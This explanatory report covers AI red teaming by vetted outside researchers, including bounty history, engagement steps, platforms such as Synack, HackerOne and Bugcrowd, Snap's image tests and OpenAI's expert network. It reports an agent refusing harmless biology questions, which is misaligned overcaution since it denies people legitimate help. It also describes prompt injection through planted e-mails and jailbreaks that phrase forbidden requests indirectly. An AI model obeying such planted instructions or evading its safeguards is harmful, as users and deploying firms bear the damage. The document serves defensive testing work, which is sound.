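# Vetted networks of outside security researchers as a way to test AI systems

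## What a vetted researcher network is and how a test runs

A vetted researcher network is a pool of screened outside testers from which an organisation picks people for particular tests of its systems. The practice comes from computer security, where companies have paid outsiders to report software flaws since the 1990s. AI developers now use it for AI red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses before attackers do. Testers usually work to a brief, are paid per finding or for their time, and send their reports to a separate group for checking.

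An organisation has roughly four ways to staff a test. An internal team consists of employees whose permanent job is testing the organisation's own systems. A contracted team is a small, named group from an outside firm, hired for a fixed engagement. An open crowd is anyone else who wants to take part, with no selection for skill or trust. A vetted network falls between the last two, since it is larger and more loosely organised than a contracted team but screens its members. Few people in the field treat these options as rivals. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended in-house red teams for organisations with the resources, a professional community of red teamers drawn from several organisations, and bounties for individuals with no tie to the developer. They expected a shared community to spread the cost and give smaller companies access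 to good testers, but worried that its members might all come to test in the same way.

Much of the work concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce something its developer has trained or told it to refuse. Suppose a travel agency tells its chat assistant never to mock rival agencies. The assistant refuses a direct request for insults, but writes them when a customer asks for a comic sketch in which a pirate reviews the competition. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that works across many prohibited questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques.

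Indirect prompt injection targets an AI agent, a system that reads material and acts on it for a user, by placing instructions in that material. Suppose the agency's assistant opens a hotel's confirmation e-mail to find the dates, and the e-mail contains an instruction telling any AI reader to finish with a limerick. The customer then gets the dates and a limerick. Testers care because a similar instruction could make the assistant change a booking.

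### Where bounties and penetration tests came from

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system within an agreed written scope, which lists the systems, behaviours and methods that are allowed and those that are not. The practice goes back at least to the "tiger teams" of the early 1970s, for which James P. Anderson laid out a procedure in a 1972 report, according to Infosec Institute's *The history of penetration testing*. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. According to an archive at the University of Fribourg, the first one dates from 10 October 1995, when the browser company Netscape invited users to report bugs in a test version of Navigator 2.0. Netscape paid in cash and merchandise. The idea took off only nine years later, when Mozilla offered $500 for a critical flaw, according to Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs,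 and Money*.

In the 2010s a few companies, including HackerOne and Bugcrowd, turned the bug bounty into a service. They connect researchers with clients, handle the payments and take a fee. A public bounty run this way is open to anyone, so it attracts many poor reports. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 people who manage bounties on the client side. These managers said they got reports easily but struggled to get relevant ones. Many reports were out of scope, duplicates, or raw output from an automatic scanner, and one manager called this noise the worst problem of all.

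A private, invitation-only bounty works like a public one but with fewer researchers. The platform keeps the programme off its public pages and invites researchers from its own database. Plantin and Hurel leave open why managers choose one form over the other, but their interviews show that some managers use the public programme to find researchers for the private one. When a researcher keeps sending good reports, the manager invites that person into the private programme as a reward, and the pay there is typically better. Limiting a programme to a few researchers may also sacrifice less than the size of the platforms' communities suggests. When Dallaway (2018), in *Bug Bounties*, collected the views of researchers, penetration testers and platform staff for the accreditation body CREST, HackerOne was claiming a community of 140,000 and Bugcrowd 60,000. Participants doubted how many of these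 members were active, and thought that a very small group of skilled researchers found most of the world's bugs.

AI companies have adopted these practices unevenly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Several large developers run bounties. Some are invitation-only, as *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes, and many programmes focus on conventional security and exclude bias, fairness and misinformation.

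### One engagement from screening to retest

The travel agency from the earlier example wants outsiders to attack its assistant before launch, so it goes to a platform that keeps a vetted network of security researchers.

The platform first vets the researchers. Its background checks cover identity and sanctions lists, and the managers in Plantin and Hurel's study were particularly glad to have someone else do them. Competence is harder to certify, so managers rely on a researcher's past findings. Some also recruit directly in chat groups and on social media, and one manager's team toured universities to train students. Without screening, the agency would be showing its weak points to strangers. Dallaway's informants pointed out that a bounty hunter, unlike a penetration tester, has no contract with the client, and asked what would stop one from collecting the bounty and then selling the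 same flaw on the black market. Screening does not prevent this, but it gives the agency the researcher's name and, usually, a signed agreement.

That agreement can also keep good people out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter with a direct interest in a recent biological-risk bounty who balked at its non-disclosure agreement. The commenter was the sort of person the programme needed, though a few forum comments are thin evidence of a wider boycott.

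The agency has to write the threat model itself, stating who might attack, what they want and what means they have. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teamers often neglect this step, which security teams treat as basic. Some jailbreak research, for example, reports how often an attack succeeds without checking whether a web search would have turned up the same content. The agency's likely attacker might be a dishonest hotel that wants the assistant to move guests into its own rooms. Testers who don't know that may spend their week trying to make the assistant write offensive text instead.

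The scope of the test follows from the threat model. Both go into the rules of engagement, which Sinha and colleagues want the host organisation and the testers to agree on before the test starts. A vague scope produces a flood of reports nobody can use, while one that is too narrow leaves the rest of the system unexamined. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, many firms with bounties do confine them to selected systems. The agency also has to decide how closely to direct the testers. In structured testing, they work against stated targets with set questions, threat models and report formats. Exploratory testing is open-ended and looks for risks that nobody has listed yet. An agency that already fears fraudulent rebooking can make that a target, but one with little idea what the assistant will do once ten thousand holidaymakers start talking to it should do some exploratory testing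 first.

The rules of engagement should also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who test in good faith within the rules. AI testers need this protection more than most, because asking a model for harmful output generally breaks its developer's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing protections may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because standard security channels often exclude them. Testers who don't know whether reporting a jailbreak will get them banned have good reason not to report it.

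The agency's own staff should also review its safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses before outsiders begin testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute give developers this advice jointly, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. An agency that skips the internal review will pay bounties for flaws its employees could have found quickly.

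A programme manager then briefs the testers. For complicated products, this can mean teaching them how the product works. One manager described by Plantin and Hurel gave researchers technical sessions on the software's design and components, knowing that the extra work might put some of them off. The brief for an AI system has to cover both what the system should do and what it should not, or testers will report intended behaviour as a flaw. If a test may produce disturbing material, Sinha and colleagues advise hosts to limit testers' exposure and provide recovery services afterwards.

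The host agency opens accounts for the testers, specifies which version of the assistant is under test, and warns the staff who watch for intrusions. A participant in Dallaway's study said that companies have no real way to tell a researcher from an attacker, which causes problems for a security operations centre. Another replied that some platforms sell software for this purpose. If the agency doesn't plan for this, its own defences may lock the testers out at the start of the test.

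During the test, bounty researchers choose their own hours and can spend as long as they like, which some of Dallaway's informants thought made the search more thorough than a penetration test. A tester who finds a failure writes a report that must let another person reproduce it. The British agencies suggest unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. Unclear reports take up time because the researcher and reader have to message back and forth, and some managers pay a bonus for clear steps.

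The next step is triage, which means checking reports for validity, duplication and severity before they reach the people who fix the system. Platforms sell it as an extra. One expert told Dallaway that most bounty programmes outsource the first pass, while another said that Microsoft, Apple and Google keep most of theirs in-house, because outside triagers would lack the technical knowledge and because a database of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers. Outsourced triage still needs supervision. The managers in Plantin and Hurel's study had to train triagers in the product and, in one case, in politeness towards researchers. Without triage, engineers have to filter out the bad reports themselves, and if triage is careless, the best testers go elsewhere.

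Payment generally depends on the severity grade the triager assigns. The client sets the scale, and the platform handles currencies and taxes. Disputes are often about duplicates, since normally only the first reporter earns the bounty and the second usually can't check whether there was an earlier report. Researchers told Dallaway that they suspected companies of falsely calling reports duplicates to avoid paying. Participants in her workshop suggested rewarding duplicates too, or at least acknowledging them.

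Whoever owns the faulty part has to repair it, though they did not ask to hear about the fault. One manager compared the conversation to telling colleagues that "they have an ugly baby". Others described engineers who insisted that the fault belonged to someone else, and one manager had to fight the developers even for a 90-day limit. The programme manager presses them for the repair, through the board if necessary, because otherwise the agency has only paid for a list of unrepaired faults. Afterwards someone, ideally the original tester, should repeat the attack, because an engineer who has blocked one method may easily have missed a similar one. The last step is to settle publication. Testers want credit and companies want time, and in private programmes the tester has most likely signed away the right to publish.

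### Paying for findings and paying for time

Under pay per finding, a tester's expected earnings from a target are roughly the chance of finding a flaw, times the chance of reporting it first, times the bounty. In a hypothetical case, a 20% chance of finding a flaw, a 50% chance of reporting it first and a $5,000 bounty give expected earnings of $500. If the search takes 25 hours, that is $20 an hour, and nine times out of ten the tester earns nothing. A tester who thinks in these terms will look where flaws turn up quickly, report early and move on. Testers are not paid for establishing that a component is sound.

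Accounts of bounty work partly support this. Dallaway's informants described a constant race with no guaranteed income, in which very few people could make a career. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, portray bounty hunters as gig workers, and according to a summary by GCDI, a group at the City University of New York, they worry that meticulousness is lost for the sake of speed. But Dallaway also cites research in which the highest earners spent most of their time on a single programme, looked for its most complex bugs, and avoided companies they thought slow or unfair. About half of her informants called the money "just a bonus", and the reason researchers gave most often for doing the work was their career. So a bounty probably gets deep work from a few specialists who trust the host, and quick work from most others.

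Paying testers for their time removes the race, because they earn the same whether or not they find a serious flaw. They can check dull components, follow up odd behaviour that may lead nowhere, and write down which attacks failed. The host can use that record to see which parts someone has examined. However, the host now risks paying for a fortnight of testing that finds nothing, and testers have less reason to work late.

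Many programmes mix the two. Plantin and Hurel found managers who paid for interesting flaws outside the scope, and one who added money to reward effort, even on a duplicate. In AI testing, the choice depends a good deal on how well the host can describe the failure it fears. The host can set a price for a specific target, such as "Make the assistant change a booking without the customer's consent". Paying for time is more natural when the test is meant to find risks that nobody has listed, because the host can't price those in advance.

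### Where AI systems strain the method

Security teams developed these steps for software, which usually fails the same way each time, so a triager can follow the report's instructions once and see whether the flaw is there. A language model can give different outputs on different runs of the same input. Suppose a planted e-mail manipulates the agency's assistant in one run out of twenty, with each run independent of the others. A triager who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing and rejecting a valid report. Twenty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The dishonest hotel can just send more e-mails. A report on an AI flaw therefore needs a count of attempts as well as a transcript, and the scope needs to state the failure rate above which the host will act. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* recounts that the organisers of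 a 2024 exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference wanted a dataset behind each report for this reason.

Severity is also hard to grade. Software triagers can often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns the features of a flaw into a number. There is no equally settled method for deciding whether an answer about medicines is dangerous, or whether an assistant that recommends cheaper hotels to customers with foreign names is biased or is only responding to something in their bookings. Sinha and colleagues propose bringing in experts on the relevant harm, such as chemists and virologists for weapons, or psychologists for effects on users. The British agencies list how to grade severity as an open research question, especially when the grader does not know how a customer will deploy the model.

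In practice, developers grade the findings themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the rubrics are unpublished and inconsistent, and that developers have a motive to underrate serious findings because a successful universal jailbreak embarrasses them. Both writers are involved in the dispute. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper reports that he once sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply. They propose a published rubric and an appeal to an independent expert. This would help whether or not they are right about the motive, because an outsider could then check the grade.

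Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can often close a flaw with a small change to the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers a model's flaws harder to pin down because the model is shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, though the flaws can still be easy to exploit. The developer can change the model, for instance by further training in refusal, or add a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes official British guidance that attackers can get past both. Either remedy may stop the reported attack but miss a rewording of it, or start blocking innocent requests. The retest therefore has to include the original attack, reworded versions and innocent requests, each run many times.

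People disagree about how hard such repairs are. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because blocking a reported class is easier than making a model robust to classes nobody has reported yet. Progress on the harder task has been poor. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers for more than a decade, with little success. They add that software also has problems that can't be fully fixed, such as the Spectre family of processor flaws, where engineers patch the known attacks and make new ones harder.

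Fixes also don't always reach everyone who needs them. Developers who build on another company's model may never adopt the corrected version. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about models anyone can download. Even large companies can miss flaws reported to one another. Sinha and colleagues recall that after researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data, OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models with the same one.

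All this makes it harder to define a valid finding, which the bounty depends on. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a weakness that can't be fixed as a class, and each working attack on it as a separate vulnerability. Paying for each attack then encourages testers to submit twenty rewordings of one trick, but paying once per class leaves the second tester with nothing, even though that tester's version may get past the new filter. The host also can't wait for a fix before paying. Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty could be worth paying even when no fix was ready, because users benefit from an accurate account of the system's limits.

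## Commercial platforms: Synack, HackerOne and Bugcrowd

Synack, HackerOne and Bugcrowd built their pools of researchers to test ordinary software. All three now also sell tests in which these researchers attack a customer's chatbot, search assistant or image generator. The tests are typically private and run for a fixed period. Almost every published figure about these services comes from the sellers' brochures, listings and blog posts, and no outside body appears to have audited the figures.

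### Synack's pool and its two-week test

Synack has more than 1,500 researchers and has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, according to its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*. Under its published screening process, staff first read the applicant's résumé and may hold the application on a waiting list until customers need that skill in that region. Applicants then go through a private hacking contest, an interview, a background and identity check, and training in the platform and its rules. Some professional certificates let applicants skip steps, but the three AI certificates on the list replace only the AI part of the technical test, and the applicant must still qualify in attacking websites or host machines. Someone whose only skill is persuading chatbots to break their rules would therefore probably not be accepted.

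Entry also depends on nationality, residence and employer. Synack rejects anyone who works for a rival platform or lives in a country under American sanctions or trade restrictions, among which it names China and Russia. For public-sector work, it has advertised only for citizens of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A government may have good reasons for this rule, but it probably leaves fewer people who can test a chatbot in Arabic or Vietnamese.

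Synack's AI test lasts one to two weeks and covers one web application with a login, plus the application's language model. On Amazon's cloud marketplace, Synack lists the test at $26,400 and describes the team as 20 or more researchers with a checklist. The buyer also needs a $16,000 platform subscription, which brings the list price to $42,400, though customers can ask for a private offer. An ordinary two-week web test also costs $26,400, so Synack doesn't seem to charge extra for AI. If Synack passed on the whole test fee, 20 researchers would get an average of $1,320 each, so they probably work on the test part-time, some for only an afternoon.

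The checklist comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software flaws, including a top ten for applications built on language models. Synack (2023) tested for eight of the ten. Its researchers looked for prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, poisoned training data, vulnerable components and badly designed plug-ins. They also checked whether the model's output could carry an attack into another program, whether the assistant had permissions it didn't need, and whether an attacker could copy the model. Denial of service was one of the two flaws left out. Synack advertises a "Top 10 checklist" in its marketplace listing, so a buyer should ask whether it now covers all ten.

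Synack calls these checklist tasks missions. For each one, a researcher looks for the named flaw and writes up the method, whether or not they find the flaw. Synack says researchers earn steady hourly pay for missions and large payments for vulnerabilities, so one test can combine pay for time and findings. The company intends missions to run alongside an open-ended test of the same application.

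Synack says its in-house Vulnerability Operations team reviews researchers' submissions, confirms that each exploit works a second time, and removes duplicates. It also acknowledges that language models vary in their answers, so researchers have to test repeatedly, but it doesn't say how many times. The planted e-mail that works one time in twenty is likely to fail every time in three attempts but to work at least once in sixty, so the number of attempts can determine whether the agency learns about it.

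More recently, Synack has added an AI agent named Sara. Synack's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities in 2026* describes an arrangement in which Sara attacks the application continuously and researchers validate what it finds. Synack still argues that people find new kinds of flaw that automation misses, and cites a Stanford benchmark from December 2025 in which the best autonomous agent missed a critical vulnerability that 80% of human testers caught. One missed vulnerability is weak evidence, and agents have improved since. The change also affects what the buyer is paying for, because researchers aren't exploring while they confirm Sara's findings. It would be sensible to ask how their hours are divided between the two.

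### How HackerOne and Bugcrowd differ

HackerOne, which has also hosted a bounty for the AI developer Anthropic, starts from a threat model. HackerOne says preparation takes about a week, during which its advisers and the client decide which systems are in scope and which failures matter most, write the threat model and test plan, and look for suitable researchers. Testing takes 15 or 30 days and the report another week, so the whole job lasts roughly four to six weeks. Synack promises a launch in days, and Bugcrowd (2024) in as little as 72 hours. The comparison is a little unfair to HackerOne, since its first week includes planning that somebody has to do anyway.

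Recruiting after the threat model is written makes sense because the threats determine which skills the testers need. If the travel agency mainly fears a dishonest hotel, it needs people who know how an instruction in an e-mail can reach an assistant's booking tools. If it worries about what the assistant might write for a bored teenager, it needs people who can imagine what that teenager would ask. HackerOne ranks its researchers by reputation and results, though a reputation earned by testing websites may not carry over to either task. Its advisers assess reports as they arrive, with help from an AI assistant called Hai, so the client can change a confusing brief while the researchers are still at work.

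Bugcrowd's penetration test resembles Synack's. CrowdMatch software helps to select the testers, and a dashboard shows the client their progress through a checklist. The checklist comes from Bugcrowd's own Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, which Bugcrowd says draws on OWASP's top ten and adds flaws that hackers have reported on the platform. The taxonomy sets out how to classify, report and prioritise flaws in language models, according to Computer Weekly's *LLM series*. Because it is public, a researcher who disagrees with a grade can at least look up the rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that AI developers offer nothing like this for jailbreaks.

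Bugcrowd differs most clearly in selling tests for bias as a separate service. Bugcrowd (2024) describes these as private engagements in which trusted researchers earn more for findings with more impact, and Bugcrowd's *Uncover data bias for smooth AI adoption* sums up the scheme as "Pay for impact, not effort". This works well for flaws that show up in a single answer, but bias often shows up only in averages across many answers. To show that the agency's assistant steers customers with foreign names towards cheaper hotels, a tester may need several hundred matched requests and some statistics, and may then find that the difference was chance. Few people will take that risk unless the client sets the severity scale to reward such findings.

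Bugcrowd also runs programmes without a vetted pool. Its *AI red teaming for safety & security* recommends that companies open a disclosure channel where anyone can report a flaw in an AI system, and it features OpenAI's bug bounty as an example of Bugcrowd's work. A client could use a small private group before launch and an open programme afterwards.

### HackerOne's tests for Snap

HackerOne has published an unusually detailed account of its work for Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap was about to launch its first text-to-image product and wanted outsiders to test the safeguards on two features, Generative AI Lens and Text2Image. The underlying models already had guardrails, but Snap wanted more testing because of who its users are. Its safety team had defined eight categories of harmful imagery, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders. Snap wanted to find the rare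 cases in which the model itself would produce harmful images, whereas the industry had until then mostly looked for risk in patterns of user behaviour.

Snap and HackerOne chose 21 researchers from around the world, partly because harmful images take different forms in different cultures. HackerOne's vetting service, Clear, helped exclude anyone under 18. The organisers also asked candidates how well they tolerated offensive material, and the platform blurred images until the researcher chose to see them. According to HackerOne, Snap wanted people who liked breaking things and would keep trying, and did not ask for expertise in machine learning.

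The exercise was a capture-the-flag contest. In computer security, a flag is usually a hidden piece of text that proves the player got into the system. Snap's flags were written descriptions of images that would break its rules, each with a bounty attached, and the first exercise had more than 100. When someone captured a flag, Snap took it off the list so that researchers would move on to the others. Snap and HackerOne also changed the bounties during the contest to keep people interested. This was structured testing, since researchers could choose how to get an image but not which image to look for.

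Dane Sherrets of HackerOne considered the usual triage impossible for the contest because the model gives a different answer every time, so Snap's staff reviewed each submitted image instead. If five people sent versions of the same image, the most realistic won the bounty, and Snap paid bonuses to others whose data it could use to improve the model. Sherrets perhaps overstated the difficulty, because a triager can run a prompt fifty times and count how often it produces the unwanted image. But one genuine example may be enough to justify a fix if the company never wants a teenager to see that image.

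Most of the successful attacks described the forbidden picture indirectly, in words that the model did not classify as harmful. Snap added safeguards against specific weaknesses, and the prompts became part of a dataset that it uses to test its products. HackerOne's accounts don't include how many of the first 100 flags researchers captured, how many attempts they needed, or whether the new safeguards passed a retest.

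The second exercise had only ten flags, with higher bounties, and just four of the 21 researchers captured any. Snap had picked flags that it expected to be much harder, so this doesn't show that its product had become safer. The result does suggest that using more researchers helps. If Snap had hired three of these researchers at random, there would have been about a 51% chance of missing all four who succeeded. With ten, the chance would have been about 6%. A good contractor would try to send its best people, but they may be hard to identify in advance. Ilana Arbisser, who led the technical work on AI safety at Snap, was surprised that many of the researchers knew little about AI and still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

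In HackerOne's *Celebrating 10 Years of Partnership*, Arbisser says that Snap uses AI red teaming to learn "what's possible, not necessarily what's likely". She considers people more effective than fixed sets of adversarial prompts or attacks written by a language model, but HackerOne publishes no figures comparing them. She also expects simulated attacks by AI agents to become more useful, especially for measuring how small changes in an input affect the output. Snap has since run a private challenge on election safety for its My AI chatbot, and Hai translated submissions in seven European languages.

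### Checklists, free exploration and what a buyer can verify

Snap could easily check its results because it had written the list of flags and could look at the images. Most buyers also want some exploratory testing, which is much harder to check.

A checklist reliably directs attention to known types of flaw. Under "excessive agency", for example, a tester would check whether the travel agency's assistant can edit bookings when it only needs to read them. A tester with time to explore is more likely to find an attack that depends on the agency's own refund rules, the wording of its confirmation e-mails and an impatient clerk. Even that tester can find only what the test allows. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares this to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but they may expose a tester who is trying to deceive the staff. If a team's tools don't match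 the bank's actual concerns, the bank may have a false sense of security after the test.

Some checklist items are also hard to settle from outside. A researcher can find out whether a chatbot learns from user feedback, which might leave it open to poisoning. But to check whether someone has already altered the model, the owner should, as OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends, run a set of inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The owner is much better placed to do this than a researcher with a two-week account.

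After a test, the buyer can verify a reported flaw by repeating the attack, and can verify to some extent that somebody worked through the checklist. For each item, Synack supplies screenshots and a written account of the method. It also sends all researchers' traffic through its own network connection, where it records and time-stamps it. For an ordinary website, the traffic record shows which pages the testers reached. The record is less informative for a chatbot, because nearly every attack goes through the same text box, so the buyer would have to read the conversations to see what the testers tried. If the buyer keeps its own chat logs, it can do this without relying on the platform.

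A buyer can't easily verify the quality of a free search that found nothing. Logs might show that 14 people sent 3,000 messages, but not whether a better tester would have succeeded with one more. The buyer could plant a weakness before the test and see whether anyone reports it. That would give some idea of how carefully people looked, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

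### The sellers' claims against OWASP's criteria

In February 2026 OWASP published criteria for choosing an AI red-teaming provider, to help buyers distinguish serious testing from superficial offers that consist only of jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include reproducible attacks that run over several turns of conversation, new findings, and a human check of every severe finding. Warning signs include a stock collection of jailbreaks presented as the vendor's own work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that examine only what a model writes when it can also take actions.

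The platforms do best on human checking. All three offer triage, and Synack's reviewers try to reproduce the findings they receive. HackerOne advertises "comprehensive coverage" and "end-to-end protection", the sort of language OWASP tells buyers to distrust. Synack was more candid in its 2023 data sheet, where it said it tested eight items out of ten. Synack and Bugcrowd both list excessive agency among the flaws they look for, so they at least offer to test what a system does as well as what it says. A buyer should ask each for an example from a finished test of an agent.

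The criteria also include metrics, such as how often jailbreaks succeed or an agent uses its tools unsafely, and an explanation of how the vendor calculates severity. The published results of the Snap tests fall short because they include no success rate per attempt, and realism decided the winner when several people captured the same flag. The results were good enough for Snap's purpose, but the travel agency wants to know how often a planted e-mail will change a booking, so it would need to specify repeated trials in the brief and pay for them.

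Buyers should also ask how long a vendor keeps prompts and outputs, who can see them, and whether another model company receives them. The last question matters more now that HackerOne uses its AI tool Hai to work on reports and Synack uses its AI agent Sara to attack customers' systems in tests. Synack says it deletes sensitive customer data once it is no longer needed for testing. HackerOne's brief doesn't cover retention.

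The German firm usd, which sells penetration tests and so competes with the platforms, criticises the criteria in its review, *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). It thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and, by focusing on AI red teaming, neglects the websites, databases and permissions around a model. Synack's promise to test the whole application would meet the second objection. usd also rejects the division into simple and advanced systems, because a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real operations. The agency's assistant, for example, looks like a chat window but can rebook a family's holiday.

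There is little independent evidence against which to check the sellers' claims. Synack's listing on Amazon's marketplace had no customer reviews, and Amazon does not vouch for what vendors write there. Bugcrowd had a rating of 4.3 there. In its guide to AI red teaming, which ranks Synack first, the company reports 4.8 stars on two review sites. HackerOne's *Securing the Future of AI* cites a third-party survey in which 91% of HackerOne's customers agreed that hackers provide more valuable reports than AI or scanners do. These customers had already chosen to pay for hackers, so they were likely to agree.

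Public-sector contracts add a little evidence. Synack counts the US Army, the Air Force and the Internal Revenue Service among its clients, and it holds a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, a US government security approval for cloud services. That approval is a reason to trust Synack with data, but it doesn't measure the skill of its AI testers. Bugcrowd's work for the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is more relevant, because it, together with a company called ConductorAI, searched for bias in language models. ConductorAI called the programme highly successful, according to Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *Bugcrowd’s AI Bias Assessment Offering for LLM Applications*, but it was praising its own work. It also described the exercise as public, so the result may be better evidence about open crowds than about vetted networks.

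## OpenAI's network of outside experts

OpenAI chooses many of its outside testers for their knowledge of chemistry, law or child safety, whether or not they have hacking skills. It first brought in outside experts in early 2022 to test the image generator DALL-E 2, and it consulted more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. At that stage it recruited people separately for each major launch. Later in 2023 it opened the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers it could call on at any point in a model's development.

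### Joining the network

OpenAI (2023) recruited experts through an open call that closed on 1 December 2023. It wanted people with proven expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. The fields included biology, cybersecurity, anthropology, finance and linguistics. OpenAI gave weight to geographic spread, under-represented backgrounds and fluency in more than one language, and it did not require technical skill or experience with AI. Synack, whose applicants have to pass a hacking test, would reject most of these people, but an anthropologist may recognise an ethnic slur that a hacker would miss.

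Members had no fixed duties. OpenAI would contact those whose knowledge suited a project and agree on hours with each of them, perhaps only five or ten a year. It promised to pay members for project time, though the call did not state a rate. Members did project work under a non-disclosure agreement, often with no end date, but they could still publish their own research and discuss red teaming in general with one another.

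These terms are convenient for OpenAI, which pays nothing for an expert it doesn't call. They also suit a busy toxicologist who would never apply for a job there. But someone who spends five hours a year with OpenAI's models will hardly get to know them. OpenAI also said it would favour new perspectives from one campaign to the next, so it might not call back a member who had learned how a model tends to behave.

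### Testing ChatGPT agent and later models

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, an invitation to safety researchers that closed in January 2025, still listed the network as part of the company's regular testing. The most detailed account of the members' work came that July, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), 16 members looked for jailbreaks that would make the agent help with biological weapons. All had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's biological safeguards before. They tested a pre-release version with early safeguards switched on. Each picked a scoring sheet based on OpenAI's threat model and tried to produce conversations that scored as high as possible.

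The group sent in 179 submissions. The testers considered 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a look. In 25 of those 69, the agent had refused harmless questions about biology. A tester paid per jailbreak would have had no reason to report those refusals, but they matter to a biology student who can't get help with her homework. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that before launch it either dealt with each of these or reviewed it and judged the content acceptable. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the campaign may have exposed 16 serious failures or only a few.

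OpenAI also asked experienced members with no background in biosafety to try out an experiment on whether ChatGPT agent would help a novice. Participants would take two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT agent. After the members had shown that the method worked, a vendor supplied contractors trained in other sciences. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have a large effect, but it had designed the experiment to detect only a large one, so a modest benefit remains possible.

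For two days of the campaign, OpenAI sent the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process to see whether its staff would catch them. The staff caught and banned every tester who was active. This was encouraging for the safeguards, but it also shows why a tester would want a written safe harbour.

OpenAI used far more people on GPT-5, which came out three weeks later. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 400 external testers and experts and more than 5,000 hours of work, or roughly 12 hours each. The total covers every campaign, including work by specialist outside groups, so it doesn't measure the network's size.

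The network's role in 2026 is less clear. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions human experts and external testers, along with more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions internal and external jailbreak testing, without identifying the external testers, and describes new rounds of attacks by automated red-teaming systems. OpenAI still uses outside testers, but it seems to be automating more of the repetitive searching.

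### Choosing the testers and the version they see

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the four steps of these tests from the company's perspective. OpenAI chooses the testers, chooses the version of the model, gives the testers instructions and an interface, and turns their findings into evaluations it can repeat.

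Staff choose the group by first asking what they don't know about the model, whom it might harm and who might misuse it. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the chance that the model would act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3 they were more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people, so they needed different testers. Employees set the first priorities because they see the early results, and the outsiders then refine or widen the list. But if nobody at OpenAI thinks of a risk, the company may not invite anyone who would recognise it. Recruiting from many fields and countries, as the network did, makes that less likely.

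The version of the model that testers receive determines what they can learn. Testing a model without safeguards reveals its underlying risks early enough for OpenAI to account for them in training. But a model at that stage may also lack the training that makes it useful, so it can be awkward to work with and seem less capable than it will be at launch. Engineers may also have to set it up specially. Jailbreaks are irrelevant at this stage because the model has no safeguards to bypass.

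Later in development, OpenAI can provide a version with some safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then check those refusals and test the abilities the model has gained from further training. They still don't know what a user could get the finished product to do, because that also depends on safeguards outside the model. In the travel agency's case, testers at this stage could see whether the assistant obeys a planted e-mail, but not whether the booking system would stop the change.

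A pre-release version with both kinds of safeguard is closer to the product, and the biologists who tested ChatGPT agent had one. Ahmad and colleagues note that such a version may still lack the monitoring and account bans that users will face after launch. Only the released product has all these protections, but by then real attackers can use it too. A company that wants both early warning and realistic tests therefore has to test more than once. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, running separate campaigns on an internal platform, through its developer interface and inside ChatGPT.

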